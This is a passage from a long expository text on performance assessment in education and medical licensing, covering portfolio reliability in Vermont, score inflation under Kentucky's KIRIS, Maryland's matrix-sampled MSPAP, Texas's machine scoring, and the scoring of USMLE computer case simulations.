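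Other evidence points to training and organisation. A writing portfolio programme in Pittsburgh achieved correlations above 0.70 using a small group of raters with long experience of the programme. The 1993 gains in mathematics also came without a common set of tasks. Because writing did not improve under the same arrangements, Koretz and colleagues suspected serious flaws in the design of the writing assessment. They suggested narrower types of task, such as persuasive essays, and simpler rubrics, perhaps a separate one for each type.

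### Tasks as a second source of error

Even if the raters had agreed perfectly, a student's score would still have depended on which problems were in the portfolio. A student who solved the egg-timer puzzle might have done badly on the box problem. AP history essays have the same weakness.

In a 1972 book, Lee Cronbach and colleagues set out generalizability theory, a way to separate such sources of error. If several raters score several tasks by each student, a researcher can estimate how much of the variance in scores comes from some students being better overall, from students doing better on some tasks than others, from some raters being harsher, and from raters disagreeing about particular students or pieces.

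In Vermont's 1992 mathematics scores, differences among students accounted for only 15% of the variance on a typical scale in fourth grade and 13% in eighth, while differences between pieces by the same student accounted for 23% and 27%. After correction for rater error, fourth-graders' scores on two pieces from the same portfolio correlated at only about 0.39. *The Reliability of Mathematics Portfolio Scores* (Klein et al., 1995) likewise reports that quality often varied greatly within a portfolio.

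Shavelson, Baxter and Gao (1993), in *Sampling Variability of Performance Assessments*, analyzed the sources of error in elementary-school students' scores on mathematics and science tasks, including hands-on experiments. Trained raters could score the work consistently, but the scores were still unreliable because students who did well on one task often did badly on the next. This variation was the main source of error for both individuals and schools, so a reliable score needed many tasks. Students' scores also depended on the method, such as whether they did an experiment with real equipment or in a computer simulation.

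Rater agreement alone does not make portfolio scores reliable. *A Report on the Reliability of a Large-Scale Portfolio Assessment for Language Arts*, which also covers mathematics and science, describes a project outside Vermont where raters agreed adequately about the mathematics portfolios, but the reliability of the scores was still low.

### How many tasks and how many raters

The theory also shows what it would take to get a reliable score. If r raters each score the same t tasks by a student, the reliability is:

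**S / (S + SR/r + ST/t + E/(r × t))**

S is the variance from overall differences among students. SR comes from raters judging particular students' work more or less favourably than other raters do, and ST comes from students doing better on some tasks than others. E is the remaining variance, including disagreements about single pieces of work.

For the fourth-grade mathematics scale that rated how well students explained their decisions, Koretz and colleagues estimated S at 0.1571, SR at 0.0213, ST at 0.1197 and E at 0.3543. One piece read by one rater therefore has a reliability of 0.1571 / 0.6524, or 0.24.

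For a reliability of 0.80, the three error terms can add up to no more than a quarter of S, or 0.0393. With one rater, SR uses up 0.0213 of this and leaves 0.0180 for the other two. Since ST and E together come to 0.4740, the portfolio needs 0.4740 / 0.0180 pieces, which rounds up to 27. The same calculation for more raters gives:

| Raters per piece | Pieces needed for 0.80 | Readings per student |
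|---|---|---|
| 1 | 27 | 27 |
| 2 | 11 | 22 |
| 3 | 8 | 24 |
| No limit | 4 | – |

A second rater helps a lot, but mostly because it doubles the number of readings. For a fixed number of readings, adding pieces raises reliability more than adding raters. Ten pieces read once each give a reliability of 0.70, while one piece read by ten raters gives 0.50. Adding pieces reduces ST and E, while adding raters reduces SR and E, and ST is more than five times as large as SR. Adding raters doesn't reduce ST because they all read the same pieces.

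This was one of the more reliable scales. On the scale for problem-solving procedures, a single rater could not reach a reliability of 0.80 with any number of pieces, and two raters would need 38 pieces. On the scale for mathematical representations, five pieces would give a reliability of only 0.50 even if an unlimited number of raters read them.

The formula leaves out differences in harshness between raters, which don't affect rankings if the same raters score everyone. In Vermont, different raters scored different portfolios, and on the scale for explaining decisions, these differences added a variance of 0.1235. If that counts as error, at least four raters would be needed to reach 0.80, however many pieces each student submitted. The most efficient solution is to send each of a student's pieces to a different rater, so that both the task and the rater change with each reading. By these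 estimates, 16 pieces with one reading each would then be enough, which is still about three times as many as the students handed in.

### Whether the scores had to be precise

Vermont's defenders could reply that criticism of the scores overlooks what the portfolios did for classrooms. Education Week (1993) described two purposes for the program, to change classroom work and to provide data on schools, and reported real progress on the first and trouble with the second. *The Promise of Portfolios*, published by ASCD, an association of educators, called portfolios "a potent force" for improving classrooms. Some teachers thought the state's concern with scoring was a mistake. One complained that "the state wants portfolios to be scored like a bubble test".

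A teacher who learns from a portfolio that a student can calculate but can't explain a method has learned something useful, even if another rater would have scored the explanation differently. More than 80% of teachers in the 1992 survey said that portfolio work had changed their opinion of students' mathematical ability, though usually only slightly. When schools extended portfolios to other grades, they often seem to have done so without formal scoring, which suggests that they valued the work more than the scores.

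Some of the inconsistency came from good teaching. A teacher may rightly give a struggling student more help with a revision and leave a stronger one to work alone. This makes the two portfolios harder to compare, but a rule against it would harm students in order to improve the data.

Vermont's raters were teachers, so their disagreements also matter for teaching. If two teachers can't agree whether a solution is well explained, they are probably giving their students different advice about how to explain one. Koretz and colleagues made this argument in 1993, and it applies even if no scores are published. Most teachers said they gave more time to problem solving, but they could do that without a clear idea of what good problem solving looks like.

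The defence also leaves the state unable to show that students learned more. Higher portfolio scores would not have proved it, because they could also come from easier tasks, more help or a change in raters' standards. Some raters already thought teachers were setting easy tasks so that students could display the qualities on the rubric. Koretz and colleagues therefore wanted separate measures of achievement as audit tests.

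RAND's *The Vermont Portfolio Assessment Program* (1995) judged the programme largely unsuccessful at providing good data on performance but promising in its effects on instruction. Vermont could partly separate the two aims. In 1993, at RAND's suggestion, it continued training all teachers to score but took its official scores only from the central session. A state needs precise scores for individual students if it plans to reward schools for their results, as Kentucky did, but not if it uses the portfolios for teaching and reports only broad averages.

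## Kentucky and Maryland: performance tests with stakes, and why states gave them up

Vermont attached no rewards or penalties to its portfolio scores. Kentucky relied just as heavily on work that students produced themselves, but it paid schools according to the results. Kentucky's record shows whether scores can become inflated even when most questions are not multiple-choice.

In 1990, 24 states were using, developing or exploring performance assessments or similar alternatives, according to the National Academies' *Innovative Assessment*. Kentucky made one of the boldest changes because its supreme court had ruled the state's whole school system unconstitutional in 1989, and the legislature had to design a new one.

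### Paying schools for written answers

The new test, the Kentucky Instructional Results Information System (KIRIS), began in 1992. It covered reading, mathematics, science, social studies, writing, the arts and practical skills. It consisted mostly of open-response questions, with answers of at least half a page. In "performance events", students worked on a problem in a group, often with equipment, and then individually. They also compiled writing and mathematics portfolios, which local teachers scored. Multiple-choice questions did not count towards a school's result. In *Kentucky's Assessment Program*, the campaign group FairTest rated the programme one of the best in the country.

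The state placed each student's work at one of four levels, worth 0 points (novice), 40 (apprentice), 100 (proficient) or 140 (distinguished). A school's index was roughly the average of these points, with some weight for attendance and similar measures. Every school was supposed to reach 100 within 20 years, so its target for each two-year period was to gain a tenth of the distance from its starting index to 100.

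A school that started at 35 therefore had to gain 6.5 points in two years. If it tested 100 students, it needed 650 more points in total, and could get them by moving 11 students from apprentice to proficient. Schools that beat their targets received money, and those that fell behind faced state intervention.

Koretz, Barron and colleagues (1996) surveyed teachers and principals across the state for *Perceived Effects of the Kentucky Instructional Results Information System (KIRIS)*. Most principals found the programme a burden, but most also thought the benefits balanced or outweighed it. Teachers reported more work on problem solving and writing, as in Vermont.

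William Mehrens's *Consequences of Assessment* (1998) gives more of the survey's results. Almost 90% of the teachers agreed that KIRIS had led them to neglect material it did not test. About 90% said portfolios made it hard to cover the regular curriculum, and teachers said portfolios harmed teaching almost as often as they said portfolios helped it. Mehrens also describes a study by McDonnell and Choisser, who collected teachers' assignments and daily logs in Kentucky and North Carolina. The teachers had added activities that suited the tests but had not fundamentally changed the depth of what they taught.

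### Large gains on one test

KIRIS scores rose quickly. In December 1997 the state announced gains in every subject in elementary, middle and high schools, with the largest in reading and mathematics (White, 1997, *Ky. Test Scores Up as KIRIS Criticism Lingers*).

Koretz and Barron (1998) investigated how much of this improvement was real in RAND's *The Validity of Gains in Scores*, mainly by comparing KIRIS results with those on the National Assessment of Educational Progress. Fourth-grade reading scores rose by about three-quarters of a standard deviation on KIRIS between 1992 and 1994, but did not rise at all on the National Assessment. In mathematics, scores rose on both tests between 1992 and 1996, but the KIRIS gains were about 3.6 times as large in fourth grade and 4.1 times as large in eighth. High-school students' scores on the ACT, a college admissions test, did not rise comparably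 either.

If the National Assessment is the better guide, about three-quarters of the gain in mathematics was inflation. That is at least as bad as in Texas, where the state test was mostly multiple-choice, so asking for written answers is not enough to prevent inflation. The two states' figures cover different years and rules, so we can't tell from them which format is easier to inflate.

The defence offered for the Texas scores, that a state test follows the state's curriculum, is weaker here because Kentucky had partly modelled KIRIS on the National Assessment. A better defence is that students did badly in 1992 because they had never seen such a test. If so, the 1992 scores were too low, and some of the later rise came from students getting used to the format. The 1996 scores might then be fairly accurate, even though the gain since 1992 exaggerated how much students had improved. Teachers'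 views partly fit this explanation. They attributed their schools' first gains much more to familiarity and test preparation than to improved knowledge or skills.

Kentucky reused some of its questions from one year to the next. In mathematics, schools with large overall gains tended to do better on the reused questions, relative to the new ones, than schools with small gains did. This suggests that some teachers had coached students on questions they remembered from earlier tests. Familiarity with the format can't explain the difference, because students who had only got used to writing long answers should have improved on both kinds of question.

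A performance task is also easier to remember than a multiple-choice question. A teacher who glances through 60 short questions will forget most of them, but may remember for years a task in which students had to design a playground. Mehrens makes this point in general terms and warns that reusing such tasks can make conclusions from the scores less trustworthy.

Teachers can prepare students for whatever stays the same from year to year, even without seeing the questions in advance. If the rubric never changes, for instance, students can memorise sentences that earn its points. Koretz, writing in Education Week in 2008, listed content, format, style and scoring as things that make a test predictable. He also counted KIRIS among the most serious cases of score inflation in the research literature.

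Some of the help was more direct. In the 1996 survey, about a third of Kentucky's teachers said that staff in their school at least occasionally rephrased questions during the test, and about one in five said that staff answered questions about content. Kentucky's teachers also gave portfolios higher scores than independent raters did. In Vermont, where no money depended on the scores, teachers had barely favoured their own students. One would expect Kentucky's rewards to produce this difference, though the two programmes also differed in other ways.

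Publicity can also create stakes. When McDonnell and Choisser studied North Carolina's new test, it carried no tangible rewards or sanctions, yet teachers there took it as seriously as Kentucky's teachers took theirs. The North Carolina teachers expected local newspapers to print results by grade and even by classroom. Mehrens concluded that a test's format probably matters far less than how it is used.

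By early 1998 the uses of KIRIS were in doubt. Education Week obtained a draft report that recommended improvements to the test. Its writers said they would be "uncomfortable giving schools rewards and sanctions" until the state made those improvements. Teachers would have to wait at least two years for the money the state had promised. Later that year Kentucky replaced KIRIS with a more traditional test that still had constructed-response questions. Multiple-choice questions began to count in 1999, and writing portfolios lasted until 2009.

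### Maryland's tests of schools

Maryland introduced its School Performance Assessment Program, or MSPAP, in 1991, for students in grades 3, 5 and 8. Every question belonged to a longer task built around a theme, and many tasks combined several subjects. Students might carry out a science experiment or work in a group before writing their answers. Teams of Maryland teachers scored the answers. As in Kentucky, schools could win money for good results, and the state could take over schools that did badly.

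Maryland designed the test to measure schools. The Abell Foundation's *Psychometric Review of the MSPAP*, written about ten years into the programme, explains that each year's assessment had 20 tasks and each student took only six or seven of them, assigned at random, a method called matrix sampling. In a school with 60 third-graders, about 20 would answer each task, so the school's average would reflect all 20 tasks even though no student had time for more than seven.

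This largely solves the problem Vermont had with students doing well on one task and badly on another, but only for school scores. Two classmates might have taken different tasks, so a difference in their scores could come from the tasks rather than from what they knew. Maryland could produce a score for each student but recommended against using it.

Much of the evidence suggests that the programme changed teaching, as the state had intended. Suzanne Lane, Carol Parke and Clement Stone surveyed teachers and collected classroom materials, and found that schools whose teachers reported more of the instruction MSPAP encouraged tended to score higher on it. This is weaker evidence of learning than it looks, because the study used MSPAP scores as the outcome. Teachers who set many similar tasks might raise scores by making the tasks familiar, as Kentucky's teachers thought they had done.

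In a 1996 survey by Koretz and others, which Mehrens summarises, about half of the teachers and three-quarters of the principals said they generally supported MSPAP, but 35% of the teachers opposed it. Students were writing more, which was one of the aims, but many teachers thought the emphasis on writing was excessive and said it made some students' ability in mathematics hard to judge. In Messick's terms, writing skill had become a source of construct-irrelevant variance in mathematics scores. About 40% of fifth-grade teachers strongly agreed that the test included tasks unsuitable for children of that age.

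MSPAP may also have had Kentucky's problem with repeated questions. About two-thirds of the tasks in each assessment had appeared in previous years, according to the Abell Foundation. Repeating tasks helps put different years' scores on the same scale, but it also lets teachers who remember a task prepare students for it.

Technical reviews found the programme reasonably reliable and valid, but some schools' results varied widely from year to year. Keller (2002) reported in *Controversy Surrounds Release Of Maryland Test Results* that, in the results released in early 2002, average composite scores fell by ten or more percentage points at three times as many schools as the year before. The state delayed the results for two months while experts checked them, then declared them sound, but the superintendent of the largest district kept questioning them publicly.

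### California's single year

California had the shortest trial. Its Learning Assessment System (CLAS) began in 1993 and used essays, group activities and portfolios. Students also had to reflect on the thinking behind some of their answers. Parents objected almost at once that the scoring was subjective and that questions about feelings invaded students' privacy.

Specialists had a different complaint. A panel that evaluated the programme concluded that California and other states were under pressure to produce dependable results "when the groundwork for accurate performance assessment has not been laid", as Education Week reported in 1995. Governor Pete Wilson vetoed the programme's renewal in 1994. Kirst and Mazzeo (1996) treat the programme's end as the collapse of a political coalition. Policymakers had agreed on a new test but not on what it was for, so when parents and specialists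 attacked it, few defended it.

Maryland's test lasted eleven years, and Education Week reported in 1995 that it had come through some difficulties. It closely resembled California's test, so good design can't fully explain why it survived so much longer than California's. *Performance Assessment 2.0* (Wei, Pecheone and Wilczak, 2014) reviewed nine programmes and drew on interviews with 30 people who had run or studied them. It attributes why some programmes lasted longer to continuity of political leadership, technical quality and support from teachers.

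### Why states retreated

Five programmes ended as follows, according to Wei and colleagues and the National Academies:

| Programme | Years | Comparable scores for each student | What went wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| California (CLAS) | 1993–94 | No | Objections to content, doubts about scoring and sampling |
| Kentucky (KIRIS) | 1991–98 | No | Reliability, inflated gains |
| Maryland (MSPAP) | 1991–2002 | No | Swings in school scores, the federal law of 2001 |
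| Washington (WASL) | 1996–2009 | Yes | Testing time, rising contract costs, low pass rates |
| Nebraska (STARS) | 2001–09 | Varied by district | Local tests that were hard to compare |

The federal law of 2001 did not simply end successful performance-test programmes. California and Kentucky had given up their tests years earlier. Washington's test gave every student a score, so it could meet the law's main requirement, but the state dropped it anyway.

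The cost of these tests was a problem for states. Vermont spent $13 per student on scoring alone. According to the Hoover Institution, the economist Lawrence Picus estimated that Kentucky's KIRIS cost between $120 million and $254 million in the 1995–96 school year. That is about $185 to $390 for each of the state's roughly 650,000 public-school students, including those in grades that took no test.

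Picus's estimate is so high because it includes the value of teachers' time. If written tests double as practice, as Norman Frederiksen had argued, not all of that value should count as a cost of testing. A Hoover Institution chapter on portfolios likewise found them costly and relatively weak for holding schools to account, but relatively strong at influencing teaching.

States also underestimated the expense at the start. The New Standards Project, a joint attempt to build performance assessments, had 17 states and six urban districts at its peak. Ho and Polikoff (2025) write in *Test-Based Accountability in K–12 Education* that the project apparently misjudged the time and money needed, and that states resisted standards that weren't "home grown". Washington's first contract was very cheap for what it covered, and the price rose steeply when the state rebid it.

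Testing time was harder to defend to parents. Education Week reported in 2002 that Maryland's students spent nine hours on the test over a week, and that local officials had complained from the beginning that it didn't show how well each student was doing across the whole curriculum. A reliable score for every student would have taken even longer and cost more. Shepard wrote in Issues in Science and Technology that performance tests can be as reliable as machine-scored ones only with more tasks and more expensive training of scorers.

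Performance tests also made disagreements about the curriculum more visible. Reformers wanted students to explain their reasoning, while much of the public thought schools were neglecting spelling and arithmetic. A multiple-choice test of basic skills avoided that argument. In Maryland, the Heritage Foundation, a conservative policy group, published *Federal Law Requires Changing Maryland's Academic Assessment Program*, which criticized MSPAP for testing process instead of content. Some teachers agreed. Arizona also abandoned a performance test, and Mehrens quotes a teacher there who compared teaching to sports coaching and said any coach would teach skills in isolation first.

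### The federal law of 2001

The No Child Left Behind Act made Maryland's design unworkable. It required every state to test all students in reading and mathematics each year from third to eighth grade (University of Maryland, 2015). States had to report the share of students who were proficient, both overall and for groups such as poor or disabled students, and raise it to 100% by 2014. This meant determining whether each student was proficient, which matrix sampling had allowed Maryland to avoid.

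In September 2000, the U.S. Department of Education (2000) had already told Maryland that an earlier law also required individual reports, and accepted that the state probably couldn't provide them without seriously disrupting its test. The new law made the issue more urgent and required Maryland to test six grades instead of three. Maryland replaced MSPAP in 2002, and its superintendent, Nancy Grasmick, called this "the right transition to make".

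The law allowed written answers but made them expensive. In 2003 the General Accounting Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, estimated that the required tests would cost the states a total of $1.9 billion from 2002 to 2008 if every state used only multiple-choice questions, and $5.3 billion if every state also used questions with written answers.

Connecticut kept its written questions. Its tests began in 1985 and were still running in 2014, with multiple-choice questions, short answers and some performance-based tasks, though the state had dropped some of the classroom tasks. Wei and colleagues credit the programme's survival under the new law to this balance of formats and to steady leadership. States mostly gave up group work, equipment and portfolios. Many kept a few written answers alongside a larger number of multiple-choice questions, a mix the Advanced Placement examinations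 also use.

### Written answers marked by machine in Texas

Congress replaced the 2001 law in 2015 and reduced the penalties for schools, but states must still test every student each year from third to eighth grade and once in high school. Wei and colleagues hoped that groups of states would share the cost of better tests, but one of the two large groups had broken up by the end of the decade. States have since tried to save money by using computers instead. The Congressional Research Service's *State Assessments Required by the No Child Left Behind Act* had suggested that online testing might lower administration and scoring costs as technology became cheaper.

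Texas has gone further than most states in limiting multiple choice. A 2019 law capped multiple-choice questions at 75% of its state test, STAAR. The 2023 redesign met this limit partly with questions that students answer by dragging items or marking phrases in a text. Most of these are still selected responses, near the top of Scalise and Gifford's scale. But students also had to write far more than before, including an essay in every reading test.

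Texas hired about 6,000 temporary scorers in 2023, then switched most of the scoring to a computer program trained on about 3,000 answers that people had already scored in two rounds. The program gives each score a confidence rating. People score the answers with low ratings and those that look unusual, such as answers with slang or in another language, and they check a sample of the rest. They were due to review about a quarter of all answers in 2024, and the state needed fewer than 2,000 scorers. The Texas Education Agency expected to save $15 million to $20 million a year.

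After the program's first use, in December 2023, school superintendents complained of a sharp rise in the number of written answers that scored zero. The agency replied that students who take the test in December, many of whom are retaking it, differ from those who take it in spring. Dallas later asked for about 4,600 tests to be rescored, and about 2,000 received higher scores. The human checks had therefore missed many scores that a second reading would change. The results don't show how often the program errs overall, because the district presumably picked tests whose scores looked too low.

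In 2025 Texas decided to replace STAAR. From the 2027–28 school year, students are due to take three shorter tests, at the beginning, middle and end of the year, with results within days. Legislators were responding to complaints that a single long test in spring puts too much pressure on students and gives teachers too little information, too late. Thousands of human scorers would find it very hard to return results that quickly three times a year, so any written questions on the new tests will depend even more on machine scoring.

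Cheaper scoring removes one of the reasons states gave for dropping written answers. It does little to reduce the time students spend writing or the unevenness of their performance from task to task. On Vermont's scale for explaining decisions, a single piece of work would have had a reliability of only 0.57 even if scorers had agreed perfectly. Scoring several pieces by machine costs hardly more than scoring one, but students still need time to write them.

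Machine scoring may also make score inflation easier. The National Academies point out that scoring programs predict human scores from features such as length, which people would not reward for their own sake. Human scorers have similar weaknesses. Shepard mentions a test-preparation tip to add paragraph breaks anywhere, because scorers read too fast to notice. But a trick that works on one scorer may fail on another, while a program applies the same rule to every essay in the state, so a trick that works once will keep working until someone changes the program.

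Texas could spend some of its savings on new and varied tasks each year, which are harder to rehearse. But a scoring program needs answers that people have scored before it can score others. If each new question requires its own sample of those answers, a state saves money by reusing questions, as Kentucky and Maryland did.

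## Licensing examinations: simulated cases scored by computer

A computer can score a series of actions more easily than prose like the answers in Texas, because it can record each action and when the candidate took it. American doctors have taken examinations that record their actions in this way for more than two decades.

Graduates with an MD who want to practise in the United States must pass the United States Medical Licensing Examination (USMLE), which has three parts called Steps. According to the study site iatroX, the last part, Step 3, has 412 multiple-choice questions in 2026, spread over two days, and 13 or 14 computer-based case simulations. In each simulation, the candidate looks after an imaginary patient.

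Clauser, Margolis and Clauser (2016), in *Issues in Simulation-Based Assessment*, compare the simulations with earlier bedside oral examinations, in which an examiner questioned the candidate about a real patient. Every patient was different, and examiners did not ask everyone the same questions. In a simulation, two candidates who take the same actions in the same order see the same things happen.

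### Seventeen days with one patient

USMLE's *Inside Step 3 CCS* (2022) shows a physician, Miguel Paniagua, working through a case. The case opens in a doctor's office at 11 on a Monday morning, with a woman's vital signs and medical history. Paniagua can't ask her anything, so the history has to contain whatever he needs. She already takes an oral contraceptive, which he can cancel or continue.

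The case has two clocks. One shows how much real time Paniagua has left, and the other shows the patient's simulated time, which advances only when Paniagua advances it. Until he does, nobody carries out his orders and no results come back.

The candidate chooses which parts of the body to examine and reads the findings. Then he types his orders, without a menu to choose from: two sets of blood tests, a test for inflammation, and a procedure to draw fluid from a joint. The software recognises nearly 9,000 terms for more than 2,300 tests and treatments, but it lists similar names only after he has started typing one.

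Paniagua moves the clock forward to each result in turn. Once the joint fluid is available, he orders a cell count on it. He then sends the patient home and makes an appointment for the fifth day. Before then, he gets a message that she feels worse, so he stops the clock and brings her back early. He examines her limbs and spine again, orders a knee X-ray and a test for rheumatoid factor, and concludes that she has rheumatoid arthritis.

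He prescribes ibuprofen and methotrexate. He has to specify how she will take each drug, but the software sets the doses. As he advances the clock, he learns from two messages that she is improving. In the last two minutes of real time, he can still change his orders but can no longer see their results. He finishes by asking for a specialist's opinion, after seventeen days of the patient's simulated time.

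The simulation leaves a list of orders, each with its simulated time. USMLE's *Computer-based Case Simulations* explains how the scoring would treat such a list for a sample patient with the same disease. The best treatment combines a drug for pain and inflammation with one that slows joint damage, so ibuprofen alone would lower the score. A joint biopsy would also lower it, because safer tests give the same information. Thyroid tests would not affect it. Any delay in diagnosis would lower the score too, and an ideal examination includes the lymph nodes, which Paniagua did not check. If the same criteria applied to his patient, his demonstration would score slightly below full marks.

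In an emergency, the same order can be right or wrong depending on when the candidate gives it. Another sample patient has a tension pneumothorax, in which air trapped in the chest collapses a lung and presses on the heart. The candidate should let the air out with a needle, insert a chest tube, and then order an X-ray to check the tube. A candidate who orders the X-ray first loses points because the patient could die while waiting for it.

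The score depends on what the candidate did and when, not on whether the patient recovered. Clauser and colleagues note that a candidate whose patient recovered could still get a fairly low score for never ruling out a dangerous alternative diagnosis. Scoring by recovery would have been simpler, but it would also have rewarded luck.

### Two ways to turn a list of orders into a score

An older test, taken on paper, used the simplest scoring method. Norcini, Swanson and colleagues (1985), in *Reliability, validity and efficiency of multiple choice question and patient management problem*, describe the "patient management problems" in the certifying examination for American specialists in internal medicine. Each problem listed 30 to 60 possible actions, which a committee had sorted into six categories. An essential action typically earned 10 points and a useful one 5. An unnecessary but harmless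 action lost 2 points, an expensive or somewhat dangerous one lost 6, and a dangerous one lost 12. The raw score was the sum of these points.

A plain sum takes no account of order or delay. For the computer cases, researchers compared two methods that do.

The first method is regression. Experts rate a sample of performances on one case. For each performance, a computer counts things such as helpful and harmful orders and records whether the important treatments came in time. It then finds the weights that bring the weighted total of these measures closest to the experts' ratings, and uses them to score everyone else. In *Scoring a Performance-Based Assessment by Modeling the Judgments of Experts*, Clauser, Subhiyah and colleagues (1995) tried this on seven cases and found that it substantially improved the match between the computer scores and the experts' ratings. The basic models used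 only six or seven variables.

With the second method, experts state their reasoning as rules, which programmers code directly. A rule might limit a candidate's score to 3 if they have not ordered a chest X-ray by the fourth hour.

Here is an invented example for the collapsed lung. Suppose the ideal approach has eight helpful actions and experts rate performances from 1 to 9. The regression gives:

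**score = 1 + 0.75 × helpful − 0.25 × needless − 1.5 × harmful + 2 if the needle went in within ten minutes**

Every candidate starts with a score of 9. A candidate who used the needle after ten minutes can score at most 4, and one who never checked the tube with an X-ray can score at most 6.

| Candidate | Helpful | Needless | Harmful | Needle in time | Regression | Rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
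| Does everything in the right order | 8 | 0 | 0 | Yes | 9.0 | 9 |
| Waits for an X-ray, then treats late | 8 | 0 | 1 | No | 5.5 | 4 |
| Treats promptly, never checks the tube | 7 | 0 | 0 | Yes | 8.25 | 6 |
| Does everything promptly, adds 12 needless tests | 8 | 12 | 0 | Yes | 6.0 | 9 |

In the regression, strengths can make up for weaknesses. Forgetting to check the tube lowers the third candidate's score by only 0.75 points, the same as forgetting any other helpful action. Under the rules, one omission can count as serious whatever else the candidate did, but the rules cover only situations that their writers anticipated. They don't cover needless tests here, so the fourth candidate gets full marks.

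A scoring system can also combine the two methods, using a rule to define a variable and a regression to set its weight in the score. Clauser and colleagues give the example of a variable that equals 1 only if the candidate ordered a bacterial culture within eight hours and before giving an antibiotic.

### Agreement with the experts

People have long used regression equations to imitate expert judgement. About a century ago Henry Wallace, later US vice president, suggested using them to judge the quality of corn. Clauser and colleagues report that in medicine, regression scores generally correlate slightly better with expert ratings than two experts' ratings correlate with each other. This can happen because an equation applies the same weights to every performance, while a person gets tired or happens to notice different things.

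A 1997 comparison on the medical cases found that regression scores generally matched expert ratings better than rule-based scores did. By 2010 rule-based scores matched them about as well, and the researchers thought this was because their methods for getting experts to explain their decisions had improved. Margolis and Clauser (2020) recount that the examination moved from regression to rules. Physicians can read a rule and object to it more easily than they can a set of regression weights.

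But matching one panel of experts is not enough, since another panel might have wanted something else. When three independent groups of experts provided the ratings for regressions, the choice of group made only a modest difference to the scores. A 2013 study compared rules from different groups of experts, and the scores those rules gave the same cases correlated only moderately. The researchers couldn't tell whether the experts disagreed about medicine or had merely answered the questions differently.

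The invented example suggests why rules might be more sensitive to the choice of panel. If another panel's ratings had led to a weight of 0.6 for helpful actions instead of 0.75, all four scores would change, but the candidates would stay in the same order. If another panel had set the time limit at five minutes instead of ten, a candidate who used the needle after seven minutes would score 4 instead of 9.

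In *Comparison of Automated Scoring Methods for a Computerized Performance Assessment of Clinical Judgment*, Harik, Baldwin and Clauser (2013) compared five strategies for scoring the simulations by computer. General procedures that apply across cases work, but their scores agree with the experts less well than scores from procedures built for each case. Each new case therefore needs many hours of physicians' time before the computer can score anyone on it.

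### What the cases cost in precision

A doctor who manages one patient well may manage the next badly, much as quality varied within Vermont's portfolios. *Scoring Computerized Patient Simulations* (Julian, 1990) reports an average correlation of 0.35 between scores on different cases in trials of an early version of the simulations. Scores on eight cases together had a reliability of 0.80 in obstetrics and gynaecology and 0.75 in surgery. Each of those tests covered only one specialty, whereas Step 3 covers them all, so scores on its cases may well correlate less strongly.

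Norcini and colleagues compared paper patient management problems with multiple-choice questions for the same testing time, using three years of the internal medicine examination, which 7,000 to 8,000 candidates took each year. Four hours of patient management problems had a reliability of 0.63 to 0.70, and four hours of multiple-choice questions had a reliability of 0.85 to 0.88. By the Spearman–Brown formula, the 1981 figures correspond to 0.34 and 0.59 for a single hour. Candidates would have needed about eleven hours of patient management problems to get a score as reliable as one from four hours of multiple-choice questions.

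The two parts also seemed to measure nearly the same thing, with corrected correlations of 0.92, 0.86 and 0.93 in the three years. Norcini and colleagues then looked at how well each part predicted the ratings candidates received from their training programme directors. Together the parts explained only 12% to 15% of the variance in the ratings. Of that, the patient problems added 3%, 9% and 13% in successive years beyond what the multiple-choice questions explained.

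Those correlations may not hold for the computer cases. The paper problems printed every available action, so they were very long multiple-choice questions. In the computer cases, candidates have to think of the actions themselves, and the experiments on proposing and picking scientific hypotheses suggest that this can be a separate ability from choosing from a list. The paper problems do show that a realistic patient story isn't enough to make a test measure something new.

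A better argument for the simulations is that Step 3 is so long that the multiple-choice questions they displace would have added very little reliability. When Clauser and colleagues wrote, the cases took four hours, nearly 30% of the examination, which left about ten hours for multiple-choice. If those questions were as reliable per hour as the 1981 internal medicine questions, ten hours would have a reliability of 0.93, and using all fourteen hours for multiple-choice would raise it only to 0.95. In a four-hour examination, giving half the time to simulations would cut the reliability of the multiple-choice part from 0.85 to 0.74. An analysis of Step 3 in 2002 also concluded that substantial time for simulations was worthwhile in an examination of that length, but would not be in a much shorter one.

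The cases also took longer than necessary. Candidates for a licence tend to use all the time they get, whether or not it helps. A 2004 experiment found that examiners could cut the time for individual cases by 20% to 40% without affecting scores.

### How the scoring can fail

A candidate may do something sensible that nobody foresaw. Julian describes how a committee checked the scoring of the early cases against what candidates had done. In some cases, the scoring gave credit for one action only if it came after another, but the best candidates had ordered both at once. The committee could correct this because the pattern showed up among candidates who scored well elsewhere. An unusual approach that only two or three candidates took would leave no such pattern. The committee also reviewed actions it had not anticipated, but usually added them to the scoring as risks to avoid, so they seldom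 earned credit.

USMLE says that its criteria allow for more than one correct approach. Designers can also make unexpected approaches less likely by leaving information out of a case. Clauser and colleagues point out that a real patient often has a thick file of old records. Including one would be realistic, but an especially capable candidate might find something in it and reasonably pursue a problem the designers hadn't planned for.

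Candidates can also err in the opposite direction, by ordering everything. If helpful actions earned points and no action lost them, the best strategy would be to order every test one could remember. Penalties prevent this by setting how confident a candidate should be before ordering. With the weights from the paper problems, an action that is either essential (+10) or needless but harmless (−2) is worth ordering if the chance that it is essential is above one in six. If the action is either essential or dangerous (−12), that chance has to be above about 55%.

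Candidates respond to the penalties. iatroX advises them against ordering a "shotgun panel" of tests and warns that they will lose marks for unnecessary scans. This is also reasonable advice for doctors. But a penalty set too high would teach doctors to leave out reasonable precautions, which may be why many actions, such as ordering a blood count for the man with the collapsed lung, neither earn nor lose points. In a few cases the right course is to do very little, and candidates who treat aggressively lose points.

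Some preparation for the simulated cases has nothing to do with medicine. Blueprint Prep's *Cracking the CCS Cases* tells candidates that doing well mainly requires enough practice "to master the software and to understand the fine points of the scoring system". A test-preparation company has an interest in saying so, but the examiners' data partly support the claim. Candidates take the cases in random order, and their scores rise over the first several cases of the day while the time they spend falls. Medical skill does not improve noticeably in an hour, so the early scores must partly reflect unfamiliarity with the software or poor pacing, which are sources of what Messick called construct-irrelevant variance.

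The National Board of Medical Examiners, which develops the examination, learned from survey comments that some candidates did not understand how the software worked, so it made a new instructional video (NBME, 2018). The USMLE program later recruited candidates to try replacement software (USMLE, 2024). Free practice cases also help, mainly for the candidates who use them.

### The examination with live actors

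Until 2020 the USMLE also included Step 2 Clinical Skills, an examination that used actors trained to play patients. According to *Competency-based Standard Setting for a High-stakes Objective Structured Clinical Examination (OSCE)*, candidates saw 12 of these actors for about 15 minutes each. Candidates took a history, carried out a physical examination and wrote up their findings.

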